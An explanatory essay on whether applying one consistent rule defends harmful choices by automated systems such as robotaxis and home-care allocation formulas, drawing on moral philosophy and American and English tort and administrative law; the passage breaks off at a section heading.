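# Consistency of decision rules as a legal and ethical standard for automated choices

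## What does it mean to defend a harmful choice by pointing to a consistent rule?

Computer systems now make many decisions that officials, clerks and drivers used to make one at a time. They approve loan applications, select tax returns for audit, allot hours of publicly paid care and steer taxis through traffic. Each system uses a *decision rule*, which maps the facts of a case to an outcome, whether people wrote it or a computer derived it from data. Some rules make *harmful tradeoffs*, which accept harm or risk to some people to spare others or save money. When someone harmed by the rule complains, the operator may answer that the system applied the same rule to everyone and that nobody intended any harm.

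That answer bundles together several claims, some much easier to prove than others. Two invented cases help to pull them apart.

### A robotaxi and a home-care formula

A firm runs driverless taxis. Before launch, its engineers decided what a car should do when someone steps into the road too close for it to stop in time. The software estimates each person's chance of serious injury under every possible manoeuvre, adds the chances with equal weight, and chooses the manoeuvre with the lowest total. A pedestrian then walks out from behind a van. Braking in a straight line would give the pedestrian a 60% chance of serious injury and the passenger 1%. Swerving into a parked lorry would cut the pedestrian's chance to 5% and raise the passenger's to 11%. The expected number of serious injuries is 0.61 for braking and 0.16 for swerving, so the car swerves. The pedestrian is unhurt and the passenger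 breaks her back.

In the second case, a public agency with a fixed budget and a waiting list pays carers to help disabled people wash, dress and eat at home. The agency replaces its nurses' individual judgement with a formula that calculates each person's weekly hours of care from a questionnaire. One man's hours fall from 50 to 30 although his condition has not changed, and the 20 hours go to two people who previously had none.

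The second case, *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (2020), stays close to real events. It describes Bradley Ledgerwood, an Arkansas man whose parents provided his care. The state paid for 56 hours of care a week based on a nurse's assessment, but only 32 after it adopted an algorithm-driven tool. Arkansas officials defended the change as more objective and said the old system had been vulnerable to favouritism. Recipients replied that the state had produced no evidence of favouritism.

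### The defence at its strongest

At its strongest, the robotaxi firm's defence is that it fixed the rule before anyone knew who would be in the car, that it applied the rule on every trip to every passenger, and that nobody at the firm wished this woman any harm.

This defense is appealing largely because the alternative is human discretion. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) fitted models to individual judges' past decisions and then tried each judge's models on other judges' cases. Most of the judges were inconsistent with one another. For example, the models that captured judge 16's decisions failed on those of judges 1 and 8, though some of that failure could come from judges seeing different kinds of cases. A person whom another judge would have treated better has a real grievance, and a single fixed rule removes it.

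Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) point out in *Accountable Algorithms* that fixing the rule early also guards against targeting, because an operator who does not yet know whom the rule will affect has less chance to shape it against a particular person. They trace the idea to American due process, under which the Supreme Court has long required rules to apply generally and not single out individual cases.

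### Four things "consistent" can mean

The least demanding sense of consistency is *repeatability*, which means that the same input gives the same output each time someone runs the system. Suppose a programmer at a lender dislikes one applicant and adds a line rejecting anyone with his postcode, sex and birth month. The program is repeatable because it will reject him every time. But the programmer wrote the rule after he applied, in order to target him, and it rejects him even if his finances match those of people who got loans.

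*Procedural regularity* means that one rule, fixed and announced in advance, governs every case. An honest lottery has it. Kroll and colleagues work through the US Diversity Visa Lottery, which allots a limited number of visas by a random draw. Everyone faces the same published procedure, yet a second draw would produce different winners, and applicants with identical claims get opposite results. An outsider can reproduce the outcome only by treating the random numbers as part of the input, which is why Kroll and colleagues insist that no interested party may control those numbers. Otherwise an operator could rerun the draw until the right people won. (Cryptographic methods can prove that an operator kept to its rule without exposing everything about it.)

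*Like treatment* means that cases alike in the respects that matter get the same outcome. Two caseworkers with no written policy, each using a rough private method, might achieve this without any announced rule by awarding the same hours to people with the same needs. Automated systems tend to fail in the opposite way, by applying a rule consistently without achieving like treatment. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, describes a home-care questionnaire with a field for foot problems. An assessor recorded that one person had none, because that person was an amputee. A formula can score every form by the same rule and rate someone without a foot the same on that item as someone with two healthy feet.

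The maxim "treat like cases alike" settles little until someone decides which similarities matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* illustrates this with the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that many US states use to predict reoffending. Its critics and defenders could both appeal to the maxim because they disagreed about which similarities mattered. Computer scientists' formal version, *individual fairness*, requires similar outcomes for people who are similar on a chosen measure, but somebody still has to choose the measure.

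The last kind of consistency is *coherence of tradeoffs*, which means that the system gives the same harm the same weight wherever it arises. Suppose the robotaxi software weighs passengers and pedestrians equally in an emergency. Another part of the software sets the cars' speed past schools, and it counts a pedestrian's injury at a tenth of that weight to shorten journeys. The firm has published both parts, their results are repeatable, and every car handles the same situation in the same way. But the firm still cannot tell the injured passenger that it values pedestrians' safety as highly as hers, because it gives their safety equal weight only in emergencies, when she is the one who may be harmed. An ambulance dispatcher might show the opposite pattern, giving every life equal weight on every call for thirty years while telling nobody her method and misjudging distances differently each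 night.

An operator who claims consistency should therefore say which kind. The home-care agency presumably means procedural regularity, which the state of Arkansas failed to provide. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*, a court ruled in May 2018 that the department's notice had not described the nature and significance of its new assessment method. The court barred the department from using the method to allocate hours until it had properly issued the rule. As the department reports it, the ruling did not depend on whether identical questionnaires produced identical hours.

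Consistency does little to answer some complaints. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes comparative complaints, about how one person fares relative to another, from non-comparative ones, about how a person ought to fare regardless of anyone else. The man in the home-care case might object that a neighbour with the same needs kept 50 hours, or that 30 hours leaves him unwashed for part of the week. Cutting the neighbour's care to 30 hours as well would resolve the first objection but not the second.

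### Rules that nobody wrote

The agency's formula is a rule in the traditional sense. People chose the questions and the points, and anyone with a copy can work out the hours by hand. The robotaxi's engineers wrote down the equal weighting, but the injury estimates (the 60% and the 11%) come from a *learned model*, a system whose rule is learned from data and stored as numerical weights rather than written instructions.

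Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are the best-known example. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) explains that their behaviour depends on numbers called parameters, sometimes trillions of them. Researchers do not know good values in advance, so they start with random ones and give the model a great deal of data and a simple objective. Training then gradually adjusts the parameters to serve the objective better. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that the strategies the company's own models learn arrive "inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

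Learned rules also differ in what they learn from. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan distinguish models that imitate past human decisions, such as an essay grader trained on teachers' marks, from those that predict an outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay. The essay grader can reduce inconsistency between teachers' marks, though it may do so by rewarding long words.

The robotaxi firm can freeze its parameters before launch and run the same ones in every car, so in one sense it has fixed a rule. But the defence also requires the rule to be announced, and the firm can hardly tell the public what the rule is. Kroll and colleagues note that even publishing the source code of such a system reveals the learning method but not the resulting decision rule.

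### Consistent and still arbitrary

People often answer a charge of arbitrariness by saying that they followed a consistent rule. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, drawing on Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, distinguish two meanings of the charge. A decision may be arbitrary because the decision-maker applied the rule irregularly or made it up along the way, or because there are no good reasons for the rule, however faithfully everyone follows it. Their example of the second is a coach who picks a track team by the colour of the runners' sneakers. Even if the coach applies this rule to every runner at every trial, the choice is arbitrary because sneaker colour does nothing to help the team win.

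Automating an existing rule can at most make its application more consistent. Software applies the sneaker rule more reliably than the coach did, but that doesn't justify having the rule. Predictive models offer somewhat more justification, because they use a criterion only to the extent that it predicts the chosen target, but the target itself may not be worth pursuing. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan discuss the study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues of a tool that selected patients for extra care. The tool predicted healthcare costs and so underestimated the needs of Black patients, who had lower costs than other patients in equally poor health. The usual interpretation is that the developers chose a poor proxy for need. But the health system may simply have wanted to cut costs, in which case the rule served its purpose well and the objection is to the goal of cutting costs.

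The home-care agency faces the same question about its cut-off points. *Calculated Need*, by the technology and justice group Upturn, describes the scoring formulas that US states use to decide who qualifies for care at home. Missouri requires 18 points, while other states score differently. Upturn argues that the formulas serve each state's policy and budget goals and were never designed to meet people's needs. An agency can apply an 18-point threshold consistently, but it may have to cite its budget to explain why the threshold is 18.

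### What "nobody meant any harm" leaves open

*Non-malice* means only that nobody acted for the purpose of harming the victim. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, defines four levels of fault, which are useful here even though neither invented case need involve a crime. A person causes harm *purposely* when the harm is their conscious object, and *knowingly* when they are aware that it is practically certain to follow. They act *recklessly* when they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk of harm, and *negligently* when they should have been aware of such a risk but were not.

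Only the first level involves anything like malice. The agency had no wish to hurt the man, but it knew before it sent the letters exactly whose hours would fall, and that he would lose 20 hours of care. The robotaxi firm's position depends on how one describes the result. This passenger faced an 11% risk that evening, but over millions of trips the firm could be practically certain that a swerve would injure somebody. If its testers had warned that the model underestimated injuries to passengers and the managers launched anyway, that begins to look reckless. If nobody tested the estimates at all, negligence is the more likely charge.

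The Code nests these levels, so if negligence is enough for an offence, recklessness, knowledge or purpose is enough too. Disproving purpose therefore rules out only the most serious accusation. The boundaries are less clear in civil cases. Rapp writes in *The Wreckage of Recklessness* that recklessness in tort lies somewhere between negligence and intentional misconduct, and that courts have not defined it precisely in two hundred years. Negligence is also easier to prove in civil cases, because it requires only a failure to take reasonable care, while the Code requires a gross deviation from proper conduct.

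### Where the two victims would go

The passenger would probably turn to *tort law*, the private law under which one person sues another for a wrong such as careless injury, usually for money. She would have to show that the firm more likely than not failed to take *reasonable care*, meaning the care a sensible person would have taken in the circumstances. Good intentions do not meet that standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* describes the leading case, in which a farmer heard that his hayrick might catch fire. He tried to reduce the risk but made it worse, and the fire spread to his neighbour's cottages. The court held him liable even though it accepted that he had done his best.

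The man who lost his care hours is dealing with a public body, so he would more likely seek *judicial review*, in which a judge examines whether the body decided lawfully. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Judicial review* explains that in England and Wales the judge looks at how the body reached its decision and does not substitute a better one. The man could therefore win, and the body could still lawfully give him the same 30 hours. The Institute for Government lists procedural unfairness among the grounds for review, such as failing to hear someone who had a right to be heard. It also lists irrationality, which is very hard to prove and rarely succeeds. Under *arbitrary-and-capricious review*, American courts can set aside agency decisions that lack adequate reasons.

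### Justification, condition or evidence

An operator who says "we applied one rule to everyone" might be claiming that consistency is a *sufficient justification* for the choice, a *necessary condition* for justifying it, or *evidence* in its favor. Suppose a garage produces a complete service log after a customer's brakes fail. If the log is a sufficient justification, it ends the dispute. If it is a necessary condition, the garage needs it to win but still has other questions to answer. If it is evidence, the log makes it more likely that the mechanic checked the brakes, but a photograph of worn pads can outweigh it.

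Operators need the first claim if their defence is to be sufficient, and it is the hardest to sustain. The coach with the sneaker rule could announce it a year ahead, apply it without exception and bear no runner any ill will, and the rule would still be unjustified. The second claim is more plausible for a public agency allocating hours than for harmful choices in general, since a passer-by who grabs the wheel of a runaway bus follows no announced rule and may be fully justified. The third claim is modest and often true, but its strength depends on what the consistency is evidence of. A rule fixed before launch is good evidence against spite, because the engineers could not have known who would be in the car. It is much weaker evidence of care, because a firm can fix a badly tested number in advance and apply it to every passenger as easily as a well-tested one.

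## Why might a consistent rule justify a harm, and where does the argument stop?

A consistent rule can justify a harm by itself only if something about having the rule makes the harm acceptable. There are three arguments that a rule can do this. The first is based on the value of the practice the rule belongs to, the second on the lives that inconsistent tradeoffs waste, and the third on what everyone had reason to accept before knowing whom the rule would hurt.

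### Justifying the practice instead of the act

In *Two Concepts of Rules*, the philosopher John Rawls (1955) imagines a boy who asks his father why a certain man went to jail. The father says that the man robbed a bank and a court found him guilty. When the boy asks why people put each other in jail at all, the father talks about protecting good people from bad ones. His first answer justifies a particular act, and his second justifies a *practice*, which Rawls defines as an activity whose rules set its roles, moves, penalties and defences, as in a trial or a game. Judges work within the practice, so they consider what the defendant did, while legislators decide whether to have the practice and so consider its future effects.

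Rawls wanted to defend utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever brings the most benefit overall, against a familiar objection. The philosopher E. F. Carritt had argued that a utilitarian would have to hang an innocent man if that would deter a wave of cruel crimes. Rawls replies that Carritt never says who would have the authority to do it. He then describes the institution the example needs, which he calls "telishment". It lets senior judges and officials convict an innocent person of a crime during a wave of similar crimes if they think doing so serves society. It is hard to see who would check those officials. The public would not know whether a convict was guilty, and people would wonder whether they were next. Rawls compares telishment to a shop where prices change at random and customers learn them after agreeing to buy. Even if a single hanging looks useful, an institution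 that permits such hangings is much harder to defend.

Once a practice exists, the people inside it cannot weigh every case on its merits. A batter can't have a fourth strike because he thinks it would be best on the whole. Someone who breaks a promise can't defend herself merely by saying that breaking it did more good, since the point of promising is to let other people plan. (Rawls does allow a defence for cases where keeping to the practice would have had extremely severe consequences.)

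This fits the home-care agency fairly well. An award of 30 hours of publicly paid care means nothing outside a benefits scheme, so a caseworker can properly answer the man by pointing to the formula. But the agency's directors chose the formula, which puts them in the legislator's position of having to justify the scheme itself. Telling him that they applied the formula to everyone explains his award but doesn't justify their choice of formula.

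The robotaxi fits this account badly because a car can hit a lorry and break someone's back without any rules, whereas stealing a base requires the rules of baseball. Rawls also describes rules of thumb, which suit such acts better. They summarise past judgements about what was best, and anyone may set them aside in an extraordinary case. He adds in a footnote that practices define relatively few of the actions in moral life. If the swerving rule is a rule of thumb, the firm has to show either that swerving was right on this occasion or that following the rule produces fewer mistakes than deciding afresh each time. Following the rule may well produce fewer mistakes when a car has half a second to decide, but that depends on how good the injury estimates are.

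Rawls warns readers not to conclude that people are justified whenever they follow their society's practices. A critic can be as radical as she likes, as long as she criticizes the practice itself. His approach rules out some bad practices because rule-makers must defend powers that the public can find out about. Telishment fails for that reason, but a harsh practice that works in the open may survive. For example, a state might increase total benefit by publishing a formula that gives no care to anyone who needs more than 60 hours a week, applying it faithfully, and spending the savings on a larger number of people with lighter needs. Critics of utilitarianism would block this result by giving individuals rights that total benefit cannot override. Rawls mentions that option but does not pursue it, and says only that his distinction makes utilitarianism "much less likely" to justify too much.

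### The lives that inconsistency wastes

The argument from coherence starts with a hypothetical government that spends $20 million a year on a programme that saves one life a year, while another programme saves a life for every $1 million and has room to grow. Moving the $20 million to the second programme would save 20 lives and lose one, so the old budget was wasteful regardless of what a life is worth.

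Tammy Tengs and colleagues wanted to measure how uneven spending on saving lives was in the United States. For *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995), they collected published estimates of the cost per year of life saved for 587 ways of preventing early death. The median was $42,000, but some measures saved more money than they cost and others cost over $10 billion. The median was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for injury prevention and $2.8 million for the control of toxic substances.

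Tengs and John Graham then calculated what the same money could do if it all went to the most cost-effective of the 185 measures with national figures. *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (Heinzerling, 2002) reports their 1996 result, which was that the money could save 60,200 more lives every year, or that as many lives as before could be saved for $31.1 billion less. Graham called the difference "statistical murder".

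A later report by Tengs for the National Center for Policy Analysis compares two of the measures. Controlling radioactive emissions at phosphorus plants cost $5.4 million per year of life saved. Screening black newborns for sickle cell disease cost $236 per year of life saved, yet a fifth of those babies went unscreened. At the plants, $45,000 saves about three days of life. Tengs calculated that moving that amount to the screening would give the children a total of 192 more years of life.

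Heinzerling, a law professor, doubts the total of 60,200. Ninety of the 185 measures were environmental, and the Environmental Protection Agency never put 79 of those into force. Yet Tengs and Graham apparently treated at least 59 of the 79 as wholly or partly in force, so their calculation reallocated money that nobody was spending. Tengs answered that, according to experts her team interviewed, some of these controls might be in use without regulation. Heinzerling finds it implausible that firms would adopt such expensive controls voluntarily, and she seems to be right. Some of the unevenness may also come from the estimates. The 1995 list has two entries by different analysts for arsenic controls at glass plants, at $2.3 million and $51 million per year of life saved.

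These are good reasons to distrust the headline number. They weaken the argument less, because it needs only some real pairs like the phosphorus plants and the screening. The argument has a different limit that better data would not remove.

A government could price every life at $10,000, funding every measure that saves a life for less and refusing every measure that costs more, whether the victims would be miners, infants or airline passengers. It could not save more people by reallocating the same budget, so by the test of coherence it does as well as a government that uses a price of $10 million. In an example from Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *how to value a life*, a safety requirement costs $400 million a year and prevents 200 deaths, or $2 million per death. If each life is valued at $12 million, the benefits are $2.4 billion and the requirement passes easily. At $10,000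 per life, the benefits are $2 million, so the government would be consistent in rejecting the requirement and letting 200 people die each year.

Tengs accepts that coherence alone doesn't determine how much to spend on saving lives. Her report for the NCPA plots the most years of life that each level of spending could save, and she writes that where to stop on that curve depends on how much people are willing to pay for another year. Economists try to estimate this from the tradeoffs people make between money and small risks to themselves, and she cites estimates of $3 million to $7 million per life. Whether or not this is a good way to find a price, it relies on what people are willing to pay rather than on coherence.

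The argument also depends on what counts as the same harm. Tengs and Graham counted years of life, which makes saving an old person worth less than saving a young one. They also discounted future years at 5% annually, so the 42nd year of a rescued life counted as roughly an eighth of a year. Heinzerling objects that both choices work against cancer prevention, since cancer takes decades to develop and mostly strikes the old. Earlier analysts used cruder measures. Graham and Vaupel (1981) looked at 24 studies that put a dollar value on lives, and 15 of them used foregone earnings, the income that the dead would have gone on to earn. An agency could apply that measure consistently and still value the lives of most retired people at close to nothing.

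The budget argument also requires some people to lose so that others can gain. The person who dies because the $20 million was moved is not one of the 20 people saved, and her family may find little comfort in the new budget's greater efficiency.

### Would everyone have accepted the rule beforehand?

An argument from prior consent tries to avoid that problem by showing that the rule was a good bet for each person. Take a town of 100,000 people who all sometimes walk and sometimes ride in robotaxis. Suppose that over ten years each of them has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the pedestrian in an emergency like the one described earlier, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the passenger. If the cars always brake in a straight line, each person's risk of serious injury is

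0.001 × 60% + 0.001 × 1% = 61 in 100,000.

If the cars swerve, it is

0.001 × 5% + 0.001 × 11% = 16 in 100,000.

The town can expect 16 serious injuries instead of 61. Eleven of the injured will be passengers, including the woman with the broken back, whereas braking would have injured only one passenger. She never agreed to the rule, but on the day before launch she had as much reason as anyone to want it, because it cut her own risk by about three-quarters.

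The sum works because everyone in this town both walks and rides. Now suppose that 10,000 of the residents cycle everywhere, and that swerving cars sometimes cross the cycle lane. The firm could let its cars swerve freely, or forbid them to swerve when there is a cyclist in the lane. With some invented risks for each rule, the results might look like this:

| Rule | Risk to each cyclist | Risk to each other resident | Expected injuries in the town |
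|---|---|---|---|
| Always brake | 20 in 100,000 | 61 in 100,000 | 56.9 |
| Swerve freely | 50 in 100,000 | 16 in 100,000 | 19.4 |
| Swerve unless a cyclist is in the lane | 20 in 100,000 | 25 in 100,000 | 24.5 |

Swerving freely causes the fewest injuries overall, and the software counts each cyclist equally. But it more than doubles the cyclists' risk, and they would have no reason of their own to accept it. Everyone could accept the restricted rule because it raises nobody's risk above what it was under braking, but it causes about five more injuries than swerving freely. A firm that relies on prior consent has to know how its rule affects each group, because an average for the whole town would hide an increase in the cyclists' risk.

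Contractualists also disagree about when to judge the risk. They hold that the right principles are those that people could justify to one another. In T. M. Scanlon's version, from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person's objection is considered separately, so many small objections do not add up to a large one. But it is unclear how strong an objection someone has to a small chance of a terrible harm. On the *ex ante* view, which Johann Frick defends, the harm counts in proportion to its probability at the time of the decision. On the *ex post* view, which Sophia Reibetanz has defended, it counts in full, because the decision-maker knows that the harm will fall on somebody.

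The views give different verdicts when the benefit to each person is small. Suppose faster robotaxis would save every resident ten minutes a week and kill one resident in 100,000 every ten years. If we judge the rule beforehand, each person accepts a tiny risk for a modest convenience, as people do whenever they drive to a better supermarket. If we judge it afterwards, somebody has lost her life and nobody else has gained more than ten minutes a week, so the rule fails. Judging afterwards would seem to condemn most ordinary traffic as well, which makes it less attractive.

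The ex ante view also has troubling implications. A town might hold a lottery to choose one resident for a fatal medical experiment, knowing that the results would reduce everyone's chance of dying by more than the lottery raised it. The scheme would improve every resident's prospects, but most people would still find it monstrous. Frick replies, roughly, that a policy must be justifiable at each step as well as at the outset, and that once the lottery has picked someone, nobody could justify the experiment to that person.

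The view also favours people in immediate danger. A trapped miner who will probably die has a far stronger objection to not being helped than any one of a million people who each face a slight risk from dirty air, even if cleaning the air would save ten lives for the same money. Graham, in *Saving Lives Through Administrative Law and Economics*, notes that scholars have long worried that societies spend lavishly on identified people and too little on anonymous ones. He sees no reason to think that the lives regulations save are less real than the lives doctors save in emergency rooms.

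Frick's step-by-step test distinguishes the two running cases. The swerve raises the passenger's risk by 10 percentage points and lowers the pedestrian's by 55, and the firm could defend that step to the passenger even at that moment. The home-care agency already knew whose hours would fall, so it cannot tell the man who lost 20 of them that the formula was a good bet for him. He was already disabled when the agency changed the formula, so it must do more than argue that everyone in the state, before any of them became disabled, had reason to prefer a scheme that spread the hours widely. It owes him a reason why two other people needed those hours more than he did.

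### What does "treat like cases alike" add?

Suppose the man points instead to the neighbour with the same needs who kept 50 hours. To show that their cases are alike, he has to say which needs matter. If he can also say how many hours someone with those needs should get, he can claim those hours without mentioning the neighbour.

Westen (1982), in *The Empty Idea of Equality*, uses reasoning of this kind to argue that the principle of treating likes alike has lasted for thousands of years because it has no content until somebody brings in values from elsewhere. Burton, in *Comment On "Empty Ideas"*, quotes his claim that statements of equality "logically entail (and necessarily collapse into) simpler statements of rights". Westen wanted lawyers to stop using equality to explain their conclusions at all. Cohen, in *Is Equal Protection Like Oakland?*, sums up his complaint with Gertrude Stein's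 phrase "there is no there there". The complaint clearly applies to the American constitution's promise of equal protection, which does not say which people are similarly situated.

*Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recounts how the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart divided justice into a constant precept, "treat like cases alike", and a changing criterion for deciding which cases are alike.

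Westen's critics mostly accept that the precept needs a criterion from elsewhere. Chemerinsky (1983), in *In Defense of Equality*, replies that Westen has proved only the obvious point that equality is insufficient by itself, not that it is meaningless. On his account, equality is the only concept by which people recognize that treating them differently matters in the first place. D'Amato, in *Is Equality a Totally Empty Idea?*, argues that if Westen's claim is one of logic, a single counterexample is enough to refute it. Westen (1983), in *The Meaning of Equality in Law, Science, Math, and Morals*, maintains his position and argues that the emptiness lies in the meaning of the word itself.

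Criminal sentencing offers a promising counterexample. Suppose the law allows two to four years for an offence, and two offenders with identical cases get two years and four years. Each sentence is permissible on its own. Tasioulas, in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, observes that intuitions differ about whether there is anything morally wrong here. If the offender serving four years has a fair complaint, it must be comparative, because the sentencing rule didn't entitle him to any particular number of years. Westen could answer that the offender has a right to the same sentence as similar offenders. But that right looks like the principle of equality under another name, and Chemerinsky accuses Westen of relying on that principle.

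Comparing the two offenders seems to matter where a rule allows a range of acceptable outcomes. The comparison doesn't determine which outcome to choose, since four years for both would satisfy the complaint. Tasioulas makes a similar point about American asylum cases, where applicants were randomly assigned to judges whose admission rates differed by as much as 5% to 88%. An algorithm would remove that variation between judges, but it could also be "noiselessly yet persistently wrong", for example by turning away nearly everyone with a good claim.

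Ronald Dworkin thought that the principles behind decisions should be consistent. In *Law's Empire* (1986), he imagines a legislature that is divided over abortion and compromises by permitting it only to women born in certain years. Opponents of abortion ought to prefer this to allowing every abortion, just as someone who can rescue only some of a tyrant's prisoners should still rescue those. Yet almost everyone would reject such a law. Dworkin argues that this is because a state owes its citizens *integrity*, meaning that it should act on one coherent set of principles even when its citizens disagree about which principles are right. The abortion law violates integrity because the state must defend one half of it with a principle that it has to deny to defend the other half.

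Integrity therefore differs from repeating past decisions. Dworkin's example is the old English rule that barristers, unlike other professionals, could not be sued for negligence. A court that cared about integrity might abandon this rule, however faithfully earlier courts had followed it, if it found no principle that justified the difference. Dworkin also gives governments more freedom when they pursue general goals, such as allocating a budget, than when they decide what individuals are entitled to.

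Dworkin was writing about states, which claim authority over everyone in their territory, and a taxi company may owe its customers less. Still, integrity explains what was wrong with the robotaxi firm's two weights for a pedestrian's injury. The firm used an equal weight in emergencies but a tenth of that when setting speeds past schools, which contradicted the principle behind the equal weight. It could remove the contradiction by using the equal weight everywhere and slowing its cars down, or by using the lower weight everywhere. With the lower weight, braking in the original emergency would score 0.07 and swerving 0.115, so the car would brake and leave the pedestrian with a 60% chance of serious injury.

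## Does tort law accept a consistent, well-meant rule as reasonable care?

If the injured passenger sues the robotaxi firm for negligence, the firm can probably prove that it meant well and treated all its passengers alike. Judges have long held that this is not enough. They rejected good faith as a defence in the 1830s. A century later they rejected the argument that a whole industry did the same thing, which is a stronger defence than one firm's uniformity.

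### Good faith and common practice

In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), Vaughan sued his neighbour Menlove, a farmer whose hayrick had caught fire and burned down Vaughan's cottages. People had warned Menlove for about five weeks, but he was insured and said he would chance it, though he did cut a sort of chimney through the rick. His lawyers argued that the jury should have considered only whether he had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgement, since he should not be liable for being less intelligent than others. Chief Justice Tindal replied that judgement varies as much as the length of people's feet, so a standard based on each person's own judgement would be no standard at all. He held that the jury was right to compare Menlove with a man of ordinary prudence.

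The robotaxi firm's defense is weaker than Menlove's. He claimed to have done his best, whereas the firm claims only that nobody wanted to hurt the passenger. If sensible engineers would have checked the injury estimates against real crashes and the firm's engineers did not, the firm was careless, even if nobody there meant her any harm.

The firm might have a stronger defense if it showed that every robotaxi company does the same, but a common practice can still be negligent. In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio. With one, a careful master would have heard the forecast and taken shelter. Hardly any tug owners supplied radios at the time, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) the American judge Learned Hand still held the tugs' owners liable.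 He accepted that common practice is usually a fair guide to reasonable care, but said that a whole trade may be too slow to adopt a new device, and that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

Industry custom is at least some evidence of what sensible people do, because many firms have arrived at it separately, but a single firm's habit of doing the same thing in all its cars is not evidence of this.

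### Which precautions does the firm owe?

Hand offered a way to work this out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). One afternoon in January 1944 a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbour, struck a tanker and sank with a cargo of flour. Her bargee, the man whose job was to look after her, had been ashore for 21 hours. If he had been aboard, he could have raised the alarm while nearby tugs still had time to pump her out. Hand compared the burden of taking a precaution (*B*) with the probability of an accident without it (*P*) multiplied by the loss the accident would cause (*L*). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

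*B* < *P* × *L*.

In a crowded wartime harbour, during working hours, he thought it fair to expect the owner to keep a man on board.

Suppose the robotaxi firm has 5,000 cars, which between them make 200 emergency swerves a year, and that a serious injury represents a loss of $1 million. The passenger's lawyer finds that the firm could have added software that tightens the seat belt just before a swerve, cutting the passenger's risk of serious injury from 11% to 6%. Over a year it would prevent

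200 × (11% − 6%) = 10 serious injuries,

worth $10 million. If the software costs $2 million a year to develop and maintain, the firm was negligent to leave it out. A stronger cabin might lower the risk by one more percentage point, preventing two injuries a year worth $2 million. At $3,000 per car per year it would cost $15 million, so the firm does not owe its passengers a stronger cabin.

The swerve itself looks reasonable under this reasoning, because it adds 10 percentage points to the passenger's risk and takes 55 off the pedestrian's. A lawyer who attacks only the choice between swerving and braking will probably lose. She has a better chance if she focuses on what the firm could have done before and around the swerve, such as having the car slow down beside parked vans.

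The calculation is the same even though the belt software is missing from every car. Each car's share of the cost is $400 and the expected benefit per car is $2,000, so the firm has made the same mistake 5,000 times. The size of the fleet counts against the firm. The owner of one robotaxi could hardly justify spending $2 million a year to avoid an expected loss of $2,000, but a firm can write the software once and copy it to all its cars. With these numbers, the precaution is worth its cost once the fleet passes 1,000 cars.

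The answer also depends on the price of an injury. At $100,000 each, the ten injuries would come to $1 million and the belt software would not be worth buying. A firm may have used that price in every calculation it ever made, but a jury can still decide that a broken back is worse than that. In practice courts rarely put numbers into Hand's formula at all, and Hand later admitted that its terms mostly resist measurement. (Juries may also take badly to a firm that did such sums in advance, sometimes to the point of awarding punitive damages.)

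In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across an unlit road in Tempe, Arizona. Marchant and Bazzi, in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, write that a human driver would probably have hit her too. But the car's laser sensors reportedly detected her six seconds before the crash, which was long enough to stop. Uber had disabled automatic braking, which it told investigators was to avoid erratic braking, and was relying on a safety driver, who was watching television on her phone. Leaving automatic braking on would have been a real burden, since a car that brakes unnecessarily may cause other crashes, but that seems a poor reason to depend on one bored person's attention. Uber settled with the family on undisclosed terms, so no court decided whether to compare the car with a human driver or with what the car itself could have done.

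### The same flaw in every car

The passenger may not need to prove carelessness, because under strict products liability an American manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it took all reasonable care. Lawfare traces the doctrine to mass production. In the mid-twentieth century, Justice Roger Traynor argued that customers had once dealt directly with craftsmen but could no longer see or understand how factories made what they bought.

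In *Where Tech Meets Tort*, Pankey (2023) describes the kinds of defect that American courts recognise. A product has a *manufacturing defect* if it departs from its own design, as when one car in ten thousand leaves the factory with a cracked brake line. It has a *design defect* if the design itself is not reasonably safe. A manufacturer may also be liable for failing to warn people of a danger.

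Consistency is a good defense against a claim of manufacturing defect. If every car swerves as the engineers intended, this car did not depart from its design. But then the passenger will argue that the design itself is defective. Any design flaw is present in all 5,000 cars, so the next injured passenger can bring the same claim with the same expert witness.

According to Pankey, most American states judge designs by a *risk-utility test*, which weighs a design's dangers against the costs and benefits of making it safer. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, adopts a version that requires the plaintiff to identify a *reasonable alternative design* that would have reduced the foreseeable risk, and to show that the product was not reasonably safe without it. This version is close to Hand's formula, and the belt software is the kind of alternative the passenger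 needs. Some states still use a *consumer expectations test*, under which a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect.

If the firm's system is repeatable, the plaintiff's expert can feed the recorded sensor data back into it, change one setting and see whether the car would have avoided the crash. It is harder to show how that change would affect the car's driving in other situations. A car that is quicker to brake for a figure behind a van will also brake for more plastic bags, and may be hit from behind if another driver is following closely. With a learned model, the expert may have to retrain the system and test it again over millions of simulated miles. Peck, in the *Hastings Law Journal*, predicts that the requirement to prove an alternative design will not last long, partly because manufacturers can now update their products remotely after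 selling them, and that the law will move towards a standard based on what consumers can reasonably expect.

### One driver for the whole fleet

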